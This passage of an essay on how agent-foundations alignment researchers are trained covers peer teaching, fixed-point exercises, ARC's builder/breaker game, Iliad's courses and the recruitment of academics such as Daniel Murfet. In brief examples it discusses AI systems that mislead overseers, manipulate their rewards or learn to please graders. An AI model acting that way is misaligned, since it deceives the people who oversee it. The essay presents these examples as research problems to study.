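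One reader of the post thought there was too little deference, that naive ideas spread partly because inexperienced people learn research skills and taste from one another, and that the field needs more mentors who want to teach. MATS mostly agreed in its reply, and said it had generally not accepted anyone without a mentor. The field fills up with overconfident beginners who make the same basic mistakes if nobody learns what the experts know, but it gets stuck with its existing ideas if everybody learns it and then defers. MATS therefore selects people who can absorb a mentor's thinking, and relies on argument among peers to keep them from simply deferring to it.

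Deference is a more serious danger in agent foundations than in a large field, because if a generation of fellows copied their supervisors, the field would have only about four opinions. But newcomers have to understand a view before they can usefully disagree with it, and the few people who can properly explain the field's main views are the supervisors. Supervision does not always make people deferential. Mateusz Bagiński was a fellow at Principles of Intelligence in 2024, with Benson-Tilsen as his mentor, and went on to create AFFINE, a programme unlike the one he had attended.

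The organisers want the next seminar to have less scheduling and more time at whiteboards. It is planned for January, according to a later funding request on Manifund. They also want each participant to have a particular mentor to turn to, which would make AFFINE somewhat more like MATS.

### Can anyone teach the skill?

Johannes Mayer, who had tried to teach people alignment research himself, had a more basic objection to the plan. He suspected that its "deep technical engagement" meant studying the existing literature, and he didn't expect that to work reliably. He thought researchers need to notice when they are confused, keep thinking when there is no obvious next step, and look at a problem from different angles until they make progress. The plan did not mention these skills, and he doubted that the organisers knew what they were or how to teach them.

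Mayer himself had struggled to get people to try. Some of his students got distracted by a problem that was interesting and solvable but didn't matter much. Others went off to read or learn more mathematics. Linear algebra may be hard, he wrote, but the path is clear, so studying it becomes a way to avoid the real problem. John Wentworth was the only person he knew who had thought seriously about teaching the missing skills and tried it on any scale, in his MATS stream, and even Wentworth seemed to have covered only some of them. Mayer still thought the seminar was worth running.

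Bagiński replied that the organisers knew about these problems. The seminar and the first two months of the fellowship after it would focus on understanding the alignment problem, because people who know what others have tried can see which lines of thought predictably fail and why. Participants who best grasped the main points would be most likely to pick up the research skills during the rest of the year. He promised a lot of effort to teach those skills, but didn't expect most participants to acquire them.

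This is a reasonable teaching order, and Dovetail also starts its fellows with concepts. But it depends on the year that was supposed to follow. Benson-Tilsen had warned that what people learned in a month might be wasted without longer support, since learning to approach the core of alignment probably takes several years. A month after the seminar, the organisers were still looking for money for a longer fellowship, and so far they have tested only the part of the plan that Mayer expected to be insufficient.

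The organisers seem to have taken his criticism seriously. Mayer was one of the nineteen mentors, and the plans for the next seminar include workshops on research skills, such as having one person propose a solution while another tries to break it. The organisers also intend to study Wentworth's MATS stream. Someone experienced has to design the structured exercises for these workshops, so adding them would make the seminar rely less on newcomers teaching one another.

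### Evidence from university classrooms

Researchers have studied peer teaching in university science courses for decades. The best-known method is peer instruction, which the Harvard physicist Eric Mazur developed in the 1990s. The teacher asks a conceptual question, usually multiple-choice. Students answer alone, discuss the question with their neighbours and answer again, and then the teacher explains the right answer.

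Tullis and Goldstone (2020), in *Why does peer instruction benefit student learning?*, followed 208 psychology students through 86 such questions. Before discussion 65% of answers were right, and afterwards 72%. What happened in between depended on whether the partners had disagreed:

| Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|
| Student right, partner disagreed | 21% switched to a wrong answer |
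| Student wrong, partner disagreed | 42% switched to the right answer |
| Partners agreed | Under 3% changed their answer |

When partners disagreed, students who had the right answer were much more likely to keep it, even after Tullis and Goldstone allowed for both partners' confidence. Students were therefore not just following the more confident partner, which would have left only 69% of them right in the end. The right answer seems to have held up better once both partners had to explain themselves.

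*Why Peer Discussion Improves Student Performance on In-Class Concept Questions* (Smith, Wood and colleagues, 2009) tested whether students learn from discussing a question or are just told the answer by classmates who know it. After each discussion in a genetics course, students answered a second question on the same concept alone. Discussion helped even when nobody in the group had known the answer to the first question. Of the students who got the first question wrong both before and after talking, 44% got the second one right, which is better than guessing would predict. Tips for Teachers' *Research Bite #73* points out that no group skipped the discussion, so some of the gain may have come from meeting the concept twice.

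Peer instruction looks less impressive when compared with other ways of teaching. Versteeg, van Blankenstein and colleagues (2018), in *Peer instruction improves comprehension and transfer of physiological concepts*, randomly assigned students to discuss physiology with a peer or explain it to themselves, and discussion worked better. But *Mazur's Peer Instruction in Medical Education* (Aldalou, Kizer and colleagues, 2026) pooled four studies with control groups and found no significant advantage over the alternatives, most of which also involved active learning. The four studies were too few and too different from one another to rule out a real benefit. About 74% of students in the reviewed surveys thought that peer instruction helped, but Aldalou and colleagues warn that students can mistake the clarity of a partner's explanation for their own mastery, which is another reason for caution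 about AFFINE's ratings.

Aldalou and colleagues also say that their results should not be extended to informal peer teaching without the same structure, and AFFINE's whiteboard conversations were informal and lacked that structure. The bigger difficulty is that peer instruction works on settled material. The teacher knows the answer before asking the question and usually bases the wrong options on common student mistakes. Students have already had the lectures they need to work out the answer, and if a group reaches a wrong one, the teacher corrects it a few minutes later. *Using Peer Discussion Facilitated by Clicker Questions in an Informal Education Setting* notes that discussion works especially well when the teacher's explanation follows.

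Much of what a newcomer to agent foundations has to learn is settled enough for peers to teach. Two people who disagree about a step in a proof can usually find out who is right. Peers should therefore be good at explaining known results and checking proofs, and the classroom evidence is a decent reason to let them. That evidence is a much weaker reason to trust them to judge a new definition of a goal, because no teacher has the answer and there may be no right answer that would stand out in discussion.

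### A mistake that everyone shares

Discussion can also make people more confident in a wrong answer. In the psychology classes, about 15% of answers came from students whose partner had chosen the same wrong answer. These pairs almost never changed their minds, and they were usually more confident after the discussion. In an engineering course described in *The role of pedagogical tools in active learning*, discussion raised the share of right answers by 18 points on average but lowered it significantly on two questions.

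Suppose four newcomers want to show that any AI system that keeps a chemical plant within safe limits must contain a model of the plant, which engineers could extract and inspect. One of them has read about the good regulator theorem and tells the others that any good regulator must be a model of its system. They go through a corrected version of the proof line by line, and every step holds. Each of them then explains the theorem to one new person, so by the end of the week eight people believe it.

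They misread the word "model". The theorem shows only that the regulator follows a fixed rule that maps each state of the system to an action. Suppose it is safest to run the plant's cooling pump at full speed whether the plant is cold, warm or hot. A regulator that does this follows a fixed rule, so it counts as a model in the theorem's sense. Engineers who extracted this "model" would learn nothing about the plant, not even that it has three states.

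If each newcomer had a 20% chance of thinking of a case like the pump, and their chances were independent, a group of four would catch the mistake 59% of the time and a group of eight 83%. But all eight learned the theorem from the same explanation, directly or at second hand. In the extreme case, where they all notice the problem or all miss it, the chance stays at 20% however many people join. Switching partners often, which plex favoured because it spreads knowledge, would spread this error just as quickly.

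Groups of genetics students sometimes found the answer even when no member had known it, which is some reason for optimism. A group that habitually tried every definition on a trivial example would probably find the pump. But these eight people agree with one another and have a valid proof, so they have little reason to look.

A theorist who had seen people misread the theorem before would ask about the pump within minutes. *Ten quick tips for creating an effective lesson* advises teachers to let students discuss a question when their answers are mixed, but to step in when everyone gives the same wrong answer. A theorist can't tell in advance which of a group's beliefs are wrong, but the group could argue out its disagreements at the whiteboard and save the theorist's time for the claims that everybody accepts. An hour a week with each of three groups of four would reach twelve newcomers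 in three hours of a theorist's time, whereas three fellows ordinarily take up 15. This would work only if the groups also brought the claims that seemed too obvious to mention, which for these eight people would probably have included the meaning of "model".

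## Can exercises and written courses teach what a supervisor teaches?

A theorist can correct a common mistake for one group of newcomers at a time, while a written exercise can reach any number of them. Theorists have published problem sets and research drills, and this spring they added a month-long course. Most of this material teaches mathematics or the habit of looking for flaws in one's own ideas.

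### Colouring a path

*Fixed Points*, a 2018 collection by Scott Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat, contains about 30 exercises and examples of research that uses the results. A fixed point of a function *f* is an input *x* that the function leaves unchanged, so *f*(*x*) = *x*. When people ask Garrabrant what mathematics they need for agent foundations, he tells them either to take the introductory course in every subfield or to learn enough to understand all the fixed-point theorems. He thinks the two answers are nearly equivalent because these theorems appear throughout mathematics.

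The opening exercise in *Topological Fixed Point Exercises* needs almost no background. The reader draws a path of *n* edges, colours each vertex blue or green with the leftmost blue and the rightmost green, and shows that an odd number of edges join different colours.

The quickest proof is to walk along the path. The colour changes exactly when the walker crosses an edge that joins different colours. After an even number of changes the walker would be back on blue, but the walk ends on green, so the number of changes is odd.

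A longer proof counts the edge ends that are blue. Each blue vertex inside the path is an end of two edges and the blue leftmost vertex is an end of one, so the total is odd. An edge that joins different colours adds one to the total and every other edge adds zero or two, so the number of edges that join different colours must be odd. This method also works on a triangle divided into smaller triangles, which comes up a few exercises later. One solver proved the path result in about three ways before finding one that helped with the harder versions.

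The path result leads to a theorem about functions. Let *f* be a continuous function that sends every number from 0 to 1 to a number from 0 to 1. Then *f* has a fixed point:

1. If *f*(0) = 0, then 0 is a fixed point. Otherwise *f*(0) > 0.
2. Divide the interval into *n* equal parts. Colour a division point *x* blue if *f*(*x*) > *x* and green if *f*(*x*) ≤ *x*. Then 0 is blue, and 1 is green because *f*(1) cannot exceed 1.
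3. An odd number of parts have ends of different colours. Zero is not odd, so there is at least one such part. Call its blue end *a* and its green end *b*.
4. Do this for every *n*. The Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem guarantees that some sequence of the blue ends closes in on a number *x*. The matching green ends close in on the same *x*, because the distance between *a* and *b* is only 1/*n*.
5. Since *f* is continuous and *f*(*a*) > *a* each time, *f*(*x*) ≥ *x*. Since *f*(*b*) ≤ *b* each time, *f*(*x*) ≤ *x*. So *f*(*x*) = *x*.

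Solvers also had to notice which assumptions the theorem needs. The theorem fails without the end points 0 and 1. For example, *f*(*x*) = *x*/2 moves every number between 0 and 1 and leaves only 0 unchanged.

### Why agents that reason about themselves need fixed points

Traditional theories of rational choice treat the agent as separate from its environment, as a player is separate from a video game. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the problems that arise when the agent is part of its environment, such as having to reason about itself.

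Suppose an agent estimates the probability *p* that it will take some action, and the estimate influences what it does. Let *f*(*p*) be the real probability once the agent believes *p*. The estimate is accurate only if *f*(*p*) = *p*. If *f*(*p*) = 0.2 + 0.5*p*, the accurate estimate is 0.4. An agent that starts at 0.5 and repeatedly replaces its estimate with *f*(*p*) will get 0.45, then 0.425, and so on, approaching 0.4. The theorem guarantees that an accurate estimate exists for any continuous *f*, but it doesn't show how to find one.

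A contrary agent that acts if its estimate is below one half and refrains otherwise has no accurate estimate. The theorem doesn't apply because *f* jumps at one half. Kakutani's theorem, which appears later in the exercises, covers this case if the agent may choose any probability at the jump. An estimate of one half can then be accurate.

According to *Fixed Point Discussion*, MIRI's researchers used Kakutani's theorem to construct reflective oracles, which let programs reason about other programs that are reasoning about them. They used Brouwer's theorem, the higher-dimensional version of the result above, to construct logical inductors, which assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved yet.

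These methods are powerful but can give arbitrary answers. One solver's example amounts to an agent whose chance of acting is always slightly above its own estimate, up to a maximum of 1. The only accurate estimate is then 1, but it would be 0 if the chance were always slightly below the estimate. A tiny change in the agent therefore switches it from being certain that it will act to being certain that it won't.

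Another group of exercises concerns diagonalisation, in which a function receives its own code as input. Löb's theorem, which relies on this trick, is a problem for an agent that acts only on what it can prove. Before building a successor that uses the same rules of proof, the agent would like to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. Löb's theorem shows that a consistent system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" only for statements that it can already prove. So the agent can't prove the general claim even about an exact copy of itself.

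These exercises help more with checking arguments than with a supervisor's other four jobs. The theorems are standard, and solvers posted their proofs for others to inspect. One reader found a hole in a solver's proof, and the solver agreed and admitted not knowing how to fix it. The exercises don't help anyone choose a problem, though, and Garrabrant wrote that they weren't directly connected to AI safety. One solver enjoyed them but remained sceptical that they were useful for alignment.

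Dovetail and Vanessa Kosoy already expect their fellows to be able to prove things, so the exercises mostly help people qualify for a place. That can take a long time. Someone asked how long a decent programmer with basic algebra, studying two hours a day, would need to understand a technical MIRI paper. In the autumn of 2018, another reader replied that this sounded like them at the start of the year, and that they could now make their way through logical induction. At two hours a day, that would be up to about 600 hours of study to read a result. Nobody seems to have checked whether people who solved the exercises went on to do research.

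### Builder and breaker

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a procedure for finding flaws in ideas. ARC used it in its report on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem that Wentworth's Alice gave up on. In ARC's example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the cameras will show. A second component, the reporter, answers people's questions and should tell them if the diamond is gone, even when the video looks normal.

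One side, the builder, proposes a way of training the reporter. The other side, the breaker, describes a concrete situation in which that training would produce a reporter that misleads people. The builder then changes the proposal or argues that the situation is impossible. It is not enough to call it unlikely, because ARC wants a method that works in the worst case. One person can play both sides. A reader's summary of ARC's report includes these rounds:

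| Builder's proposal | Breaker's reply |
|---|---|
| Train the reporter on events simple enough for people to check | It may learn to predict what people would believe, and mislead them about events they can't check |
| Have one person run the vault, try to fool the others, and supply the right answers | The AI may use tricks that this person could never have thought of |
| Give people an AI helper that finds and explains more tricks | The helper might need more computing power than the AI in the vault |
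| Penalise complicated reporters | Translating the AI's knowledge for people may be more complicated than imitating a person |
| Penalise slow reporters | Translating may also be slower than imitating |

A newcomer can learn some general techniques from ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which recommends that the breaker look for cases where the system does exactly what its training rewards. It also lists the situations that defeated earlier proposals and requires new proposals to deal with all of them. The list partly covers another of the supervisor's jobs, which is to explain which approaches have failed and why.

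ARC offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 in early 2022, partly to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing. A proposal could win without solving the problem, but only if it took a new counterexample to defeat it. According to ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, the first round brought 30 proposals from 25 people, and ARC gave $70,000 to eight of them. The whole contest drew 197 entries, and 32 winners shared $274,000, according to LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish.

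About one in six entries to ARC's contest gave its researchers a new idea or deserved a prize for another reason. That is a good result for a written problem that anyone could download, but ARC didn't test how much the entrants already knew. Judging also took up experts' time. At an hour per entry, it would have taken 197 hours, about as much as supervising five fellows for ten weeks.

### Playing the game on the whole problem

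In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Abram Demski adapts the procedure for theorists. He sees the players as cooperating. The builder's job is to avoid missing good ideas, and the breaker's is to avoid accepting bad ones. Early objections are informal. If the breaker can find only fiddly technical faults, the idea is probably worth writing out formally.

Demski's exercise starts with the whole problem of preventing an AI catastrophe. The newcomer alternates between proposing plans and looking for flaws in them until they have a vague plan that seems plausible, then lists the terms that need better definitions before anyone can judge it. They try to define these terms precisely and check whether the definitions depend on other unclear ideas. This gives them at least one reason to work on defining "agent" or "optimisation", because their own plan needs it. Demski warns that someone who picks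 a standard sub-problem off a list can't be confident that solving it will contribute to an overall plan.

This makes it the best of the exercises for keeping work relevant to alignment, and it helps with choosing a problem. It should also have exposed the mistake about the good regulator theorem, since a breaker's job is to think of cases like the cooling pump.

A commenter objected that the game pushes people toward strange solutions, because they add a complicated safeguard for each speculative danger. He gave the example of training an AI system to approach diamonds, where a breaker would point out that the system might learn to manipulate its rewards instead. The commenter would ask which training conditions make that likely and run experiments today to find out, rather than abandon simple training.

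Demski replied that the builder can make this argument, and that players should return to ideas they had dropped when the alternatives also run into trouble. He acknowledged that he might be applying the method badly. An experienced player may know when to reopen a rejected idea. Newcomers can follow all the rules and still give up too early, as Wentworth's critics thought Alice had, and the rules don't include a way to detect this.

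### John Wentworth's workshops

John Wentworth trained fellows in his MATS stream with a series of workshops. Each day had exercises in skills he considers useful for alignment research. A participant published the exercises, organized by day, in *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth* so that others could do them alone.

One participant had a very good experience and felt that the exercises had developed some of the skills. They guessed that Wentworth emphasises some skills more than other researchers would, though many of them are uncontroversial. Another participant said the two of them had struggled to finish the same exercises in time. A later version could easily fix such problems if someone collects the comments.

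By Demski's account, Wentworth wants theorists to find "true names", definitions that still work when a powerful system optimises hard for them. Short phone calls are not a true name for good service, because staff can just hang up. Demski finds this standard too restrictive. His example is the quantilizer, which stops being safe if it optimises too hard. He still values the theory because it defines "too hard" and shows how to avoid it. Someone who learned from only one of the two would pick up that person's test for a good definition, and no exercise has an answer key that settles which test is right.

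The clearest reported result comes from Thomas Larsen, who was in Wentworth's stream in 2022 and Nate Soares's the following winter. In a testimonial for MATS, Larsen estimated that he had learned about alignment more than three times as fast as he would have otherwise. He would have studied infra-Bayesianism, part of Kosoy's theory, alone, because he liked mathematics and had no view of his own about which parts of alignment mattered. The training helped him find the most important parts of the problem.

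That is good evidence that the fellowships changed one person's direction, but it is a testimonial that MATS chose to publish. It covers two supervisors, and Larsen had access to both as well as the exercises. He wrote an overview of approaches to AI safety, went to MIRI, and then left to found an AI policy organisation. He now works at the AI Futures Project. His career is a success for MATS, but it didn't add to the number of senior theorists.

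### The Iliad Intensive

Most exercises assume that readers will learn the background elsewhere. Iliad wrote a full course for its first Intensive in April 2026. About 20 people helped write it, and Iliad has published the lecture notes, mathematical exercises with solutions, and coding problems.

The course ran in London for four weeks, five days a week, with about 6.5 hours of learning a day. Iliad accepted 16 of the 40 people who applied. Most of the 16 have a degree in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science, because Iliad selects mainly for mathematical ability. It also considers research experience and motivation. Participants received an office, lunch and dinner on weekdays, and $5,000 towards travel and housing.

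The bar for admission is lower than for a research fellowship. One person asked whether undergraduate calculus and probability, plus self-taught linear algebra and real analysis, would be enough. The organisers replied that this would probably have been enough in April, but that they might raise the bar. The physics student in Toronto would have had a good chance of getting in.

Each topic takes a day, and Iliad groups them into five clusters:

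| Cluster | Days | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 3 | The alignment problem; how companies train their models; learning what people want from their choices |
| Learning | 5 | Limits on any learner; puzzles of deep learning; singular learning theory; training dynamics; tracing behaviour to training data |
| Abstractions and interpretability | 4 | Machine learning engineering; interpretability; computational mechanics; natural abstractions |
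| Agency | 4 | Reinforcement learning; ideal agents; agent foundations; world models |
| Safety guarantees | 3 | Debate; hidden messages and backdoors; proofs about neural networks |

A module on prerequisites brings the total to 20. Agent foundations in the narrow sense gets one day, with about an hour each for Löb's theorem, agents that build successors, logical induction, decision theory, coherence arguments and the thermodynamics of optimisation. The broad field gets six days, counting those on ideal agents, world models, computational mechanics, natural abstractions and singular learning theory. The Intensive is a good survey, but a theory fellow would still have to do most of Dovetail's six weeks of onboarding.

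The published notes could also help with onboarding. A commenter who had put them on the reading list for Dovetail's newest fellowship said people really liked them. Good notes and peer teaching could save a supervisor the same onboarding meetings, so a programme that uses both can't count the saving twice.

### A mistake in the notes

Iliad's notes include an argument that a capable agent should have consistent preferences. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A trader can charge it a small fee for each swap, and after three swaps the agent will have what it started with, minus the fees. The notes conclude that any agent that reliably avoids such losses must behave as if it were maximising a utility function, which gives every outcome a score.

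A researcher who had written a rebuttal of this claim was surprised to find it there. A simple counterexample is an agent with gaps in its preferences. It prefers a holiday with free breakfast to the same holiday without breakfast, but has no preference between a bicycle and either holiday. No utility function fits these preferences, because it would have to give the bicycle the same score as both holidays while scoring one holiday higher than the other.

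A trader could still try to exploit this agent by offering it the bicycle for the better holiday, and then the worse holiday for the bicycle. But the agent can avoid this loss without having a utility function, by never accepting something worse than an option it has already given up.

One person accepted the researcher's point but replied that in many real tasks the measure of success, such as profit, does rank every outcome. That is a reasonable defence of using utility functions in those tasks, but it doesn't make the original claim true.

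A whole cohort could learn an overstatement from the same source, like the eight newcomers who misread the good regulator theorem. But if an expert notices an error in a written course and points it out once, Iliad can correct it for every later cohort, which isn't possible with a conversation at a whiteboard.

### What participants learned

According to Iliad, participants in the April course liked it overall and recommended it to others. They found the teaching uneven, and some were not convinced by the choice of topics. The organisers also noticed that students liked exercises, coding and variety within a day. The organisers haven't published scores, so these reactions are hard to compare with AFFINE's.

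Iliad hasn't shown that its participants went on to produce research, but its first course ended about five months ago, which is hardly enough time. The lack of evidence matters more for the older exercises. There seems to be no study of the people who solved the fixed-point problems, even after eight years, or of ARC's entrants after four. Larsen's testimonial is the closest thing to a result.

In the meantime, a course could run a small test of whether it makes people better critics. Participants would spend an hour on the first day and another on the last day finding flaws in an unfamiliar proposal. There would be two proposals, with half the participants getting each one first. A theorist would mark the answers without knowing which day they came from. For 16 people there would be 32 answers, or about eight hours of marking at 15 minutes each. The test wouldn't show whether participants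 can find a problem worth working on.

### Somebody still has to read the answers

Suppose a newcomer who has finished the fixed-point exercises proposes that an agent knows itself if its estimate of its own behaviour is a fixed point. She can prove that such an estimate exists whenever the behaviour depends continuously on the estimate. A friend playing the breaker points out that one exists for a rock too, since the rock will stay where it is whatever anyone estimates. She changes the definition so that the estimate must affect the behaviour.

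Then she notices that some agents have several accurate estimates. For example, if an agent keeps a promise when it expects to keep it and breaks it when it expects to break it, either estimate is accurate. She wonders whether to spend her fellowship on how an agent should choose between such estimates. Her technique is sound and her friend has done his job, but neither knows whether the question is promising or whether others have already tried it. Demski would know, since he published FixDT, a post on decision theory and fixed points, in 2023. LessWrong's *Fixed Point Theorems* (2020) now collects it with many others. She could find the post herself, but she would still need someone to tell her whether her version adds anything.

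Some exercises come closer to this by using open questions. Vivek Hebbar wrote a list of alignment problems that people had to answer when applying to work with him and Soares at MATS. *Consider trying Vivek Hebbar's alignment exercises* praises them for making people focus on the core problems, come up with their own ideas and notice what confuses them, with a fair amount of guidance. They are basically research questions, and MIRI offered prizes for answers. Such exercises can also help a supervisor decide whom to vouch for. But they have no answer key, so someone like Hebbar or Soares has to read every answer.

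An earlier contest, the AI Alignment Prize, ran into this limit. Its four rounds, held from 2017 to 2019, attracted 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries. The organisers said it struggled because it lacked prestige and took up too much of their time.

Taught courses may also increase the demand for supervisors. Iliad's *Announcing* (2026) lists Intensives in August, September, October and November, after those in April and June. Six courses the size of April's would train 96 people in a year. If a quarter of them wanted to work on agent foundations, they would fill every place the four supervisors in the narrow field can offer.

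## Can mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists become the supervisors?

Universities employ thousands of people who know how to choose a research problem, check a proof and guide a student through a doctorate. If ten of them took up agent foundations, that narrow field would have fourteen active supervisors instead of four. Training fellows might take twenty years to raise the number from four to eight.

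### Reverse MATS

In the November 2023 dialogue *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?*, Nora Ammann, Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel discussed how to strengthen the field. Ammann asked what the others would do with two capable full-time people and $500,000, and MacDermott proposed what he called Reverse MATS.

MATS pairs newcomers with experienced alignment researchers. MacDermott pointed out that many junior people have read plenty about alignment but have no mentor, while many experienced academics in subjects such as information theory know nothing about alignment and would never attend a training programme. He proposed that a junior person work as such an academic's research assistant. The two would look for a connection between the academic's subject and alignment that might lead to a new research agenda.

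The junior person supplies the knowledge of alignment that normally comes from the mentor, and gets an experienced researcher to work with. The arrangement takes almost none of a senior theorist's time.

Suppose an information theorist wants to prove that an AI system will behave well if its reward during training measures exactly what people want. The assistant would point out that a system trained on a reward may not end up with that reward as its goal. It might instead learn to please whoever grades it, and would score just as well as long as someone was grading. MacDermott gave this as an example of something obvious to people who read about alignment. A busy outsider could miss it and build a whole research programme on the mistake.

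Ammann agreed there was a problem to solve, but she did not want junior people to be central to the solution. She thought senior people would be harder to interest initially, and that workshops, conferences and personal networks would work better than open applications. MacDermott expected to have to approach academics individually, starting with those in closely related subjects and those who already had some interest in alignment. He knew of no introduction that made a common-sense case for studying agency and looked respectable enough for an academic to use in justifying a project.

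Gietelink Oldenziel wanted recruits to have three traits. They should care about alignment itself, because some people use the word for whatever they were already working on, and others drift into making AI more capable. They should believe that alignment needs new theory as well as experiments. They should also accept the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that general methods with more computing power tend to beat clever hand-built ones. If a third of suitable academics had each trait, independently of the others, only about one in 27 would have all three.

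The last trait rules out more people in AI departments than one might expect. Gietelink Oldenziel said that researchers who don't accept the success of large language models are especially common there. A reader replying to *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?* found this unsurprising, because someone who has spent a career using their own ideas to improve scores on a language task is unlikely to welcome a model that does better after a three-sentence request. Pure mathematicians have had less to lose from the models' success, so they may be easier to recruit.

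His advice on persuading them was "You don't convince academics with money. You convince them with ideas." A problem has to look solvable and interesting, and above all it has to be one the academic's own methods could solve.

### Daniel Murfet and singular learning theory

MacDermott's example of a successful recruit was Daniel Murfet, then a mathematician at the University of Melbourne. Murfet told his story on the AI safety podcast AXRP, in the episode *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024). He had spent many years on algebraic geometry and then some on logic. AlphaGo's victories over the best human Go players and an early paper on how neural networks improve with scale convinced him that deep learning might have serious mathematics in it. So he returned to a book on singular learning theory by its founder, Sumio Watanabe, which he had once put aside as some kind of crazy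 theory.

Gietelink Oldenziel, a doctoral student at University College London, emailed Murfet to ask what the theory could do for alignment. Murfet ignored the first email because he doesn't get round to all his emails. When Gietelink Oldenziel persisted, Murfet's answer was no.

He then read more about alignment and discussed it with Matthew Farrugia-Roberts, a former master's student of his who cared a lot about the subject. His reasons for doing mathematics also changed. He had seen himself as adding a brick, perhaps decades before anyone else would have, to a wall that people had been building for centuries. That is less satisfying if a machine can soon produce the same brick for a few cents of electricity. By mid-2023 he had outlined a way to use singular learning theory to study how structure forms in neural networks during training.

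An example shows why an algebraic geometer would be useful in singular learning theory. Suppose a model has one adjustable number, *w*, and its error is *w*². The error is below 0.0001 when *w* lies between −0.01 and 0.01, a range of width 0.02. If the error is *w*⁴ instead, the range runs from −0.1 to 0.1 and is ten times wider. The width is proportional to the square root of the permitted error in the first case and to its fourth root in the second. The exponents, ½ and ¼, are called learning coefficients. A lower coefficient means that more settings of the model work nearly as well as the best, which the theory treats as a sign that the solution is simpler. A real network has millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and its best settings form shapes with creases and crossings, which algebraic geometers have tools to study.

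Murfet connects this with alignment through an argument he takes from Nate Soares. Companies make models behave well largely by choosing their training data. But some patterns, such as arithmetic, explain much of the world and so may become deeply embedded in a model. The good behaviour people add later may be shallower. When conditions change, the shallow patterns could break first and leave a capable model that no longer behaves well. Murfet hopes to use geometry to measure which patterns are deep. He told AXRP that the argument was a motivating story without much support yet.

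Murfet's recruitment fits Reverse MATS fairly well, though nobody became his research assistant. Gietelink Oldenziel and Farrugia-Roberts, who brought him the alignment problem, were junior to him, and so was Jesse Hoogland, who later helped develop his ideas. According to MATS's *Jesse Hoogland*, Hoogland had been a fellow there in the winter of 2022–23 and then helped organise the conferences that produced the new agenda. But Murfet was an easy case, because he had read a lot of Norbert Wiener, who was writing about the control of intelligent machines decades ago, and had already moved towards learning theory. His story shows that junior people can recruit a professor whose interests are already close to alignment.

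### From a professor to a research group

A conference on singular learning theory and alignment took place in Berkeley in June and July 2023, and there were three more events by November, in Amsterdam, Melbourne and Oxford. In October Murfet, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and Stan van Wingerden launched the research organisation Timaeus. They argued that AI safety lacked senior researchers and mentors, and that the young people in the field would grow into these roles, but it was worth drawing in established scientists too.

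Murfet could supervise right away because he already had students. Edmund Lau and Zhongtian Chen, who led the first two papers, were doctoral students at Melbourne. Both papers were mostly or entirely complete before Timaeus existed (Timaeus, 2024).

Timaeus started with four people and about $145,000. By early 2025 it had eight people and about $2.5 million for the year (Timaeus, 2025). This spring it put its team at about 20, which means the team has grown roughly 90% a year since the launch. It is now larger than the whole field of agent foundations was in its biggest year, by McAleese's count.

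MATS's *Dan Murfet, Jesse Hoogland* describes the stream they run. Both mentors meet the whole team weekly, and at least one of them meets each fellow individually every other week. The mentors suggest several projects, and most fellows work in a team with two to four others. Hoogland went from fellow to mentor in at most about three years, in a subject that hardly anyone in alignment had heard of when he started.

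Lau took a different route to influence. He is now a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, where he has helped lead a call for research in learning theory. A supervisor who recruits one professor may therefore also gain that professor's students, who are already trained.

But few of these people work on agent foundations in the narrow sense. Murfet told AXRP that the parts of the alignment literature he understood at once were Vanessa Kosoy's and Scott Garrabrant's. He was as well placed as anyone to join them, but he chose the subject he already knew. Gietelink Oldenziel's advice makes such choices likely. If organisers recruit academics by offering problems that suit their methods, geometers will keep using geometry, and embedded agency will gain new supervisors only from people whose existing methods suit it.

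Recruits can still help the narrow field indirectly. For six weeks in November and December 2025, Murfet, the statistician Susan Wei and the mathematician Geordie Williamson ran a programme on the mathematics of AI safety in Sydney. They had noticed that many mathematicians want to contribute but can't find a way in. According to the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Focus Period, ‘Mathematical Science of AI Safety’*, Kosoy gave seven of the talks, including one on Newcomb's paradox, in which an agent has to choose while knowing that someone has predicted its choice. Cole Wyeth lectured on reflective oracles, and Marcus Hutter on his theory of an ideal learning agent. The institute would probably never have held a meeting on agent foundations alone, but this programme gave Kosoy an audience of working mathematicians, who may or may not take up her problems.

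### Iliad's conference, residency and fellowships

Iliad recruits on a larger scale and earlier in people's careers. Gietelink Oldenziel, who had recruited Murfet, also announced Iliad's first two conferences on theoretical alignment. This year's conference was at Lighthaven in Berkeley, just before the August Intensive. Conferences are roughly what Ammann had in mind, since an established academic can attend one without committing to anything.

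The next step up was a six-week research residency, which Iliad ran with Principles of Intelligence, then called PIBBSS. Applications closed on 2 November 2025. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Research Residency, PIBBSS × Iliad* lists a stipend of $6,000 to $15,000, depending on seniority. Applicants needed a doctorate, a postdoc or equivalent experience in a field such as mathematics or physics. They could attend in London or remotely and keep an academic job. PIBBSS hoped that residents would then raise philanthropic money to start research groups or support other projects.

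That goal is closer to producing supervisors than anything Dovetail or MATS asks of its fellows, because the head of a research group has to supervise other researchers. The best measure of the residency would be how many groups exist a year later and how many newcomers each has taken on.

Iliad now also offers fellowships of about three months. It planned a single cohort for this autumn and then added three more, explaining that little time may remain before very advanced AI arrives and that it had enough good applicants. The dates come from Iliad (2026):

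| Cohort | Dates | Length | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 7 September to 4 December | Three months | London |
| October | From 5 October | 11 weeks | London or San Francisco Bay Area |
| November | 2 November to 5 February | 14 weeks | London or San Francisco Bay Area |
| December | 1 December to 5 March | 14 weeks | London or San Francisco Bay Area |

Fellows in Iliad's autumn cohort get $6,000 a month for travel and housing. According to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Iliad Fellowship*, a summary the board says an AI wrote, they need a doctorate or postdoc and get help raising money for a further 6 to 24 months. Iliad selects them by estimated mathematical strength. John Wentworth had such people in mind when he said that the core problems need the ability of a physics postdoc.

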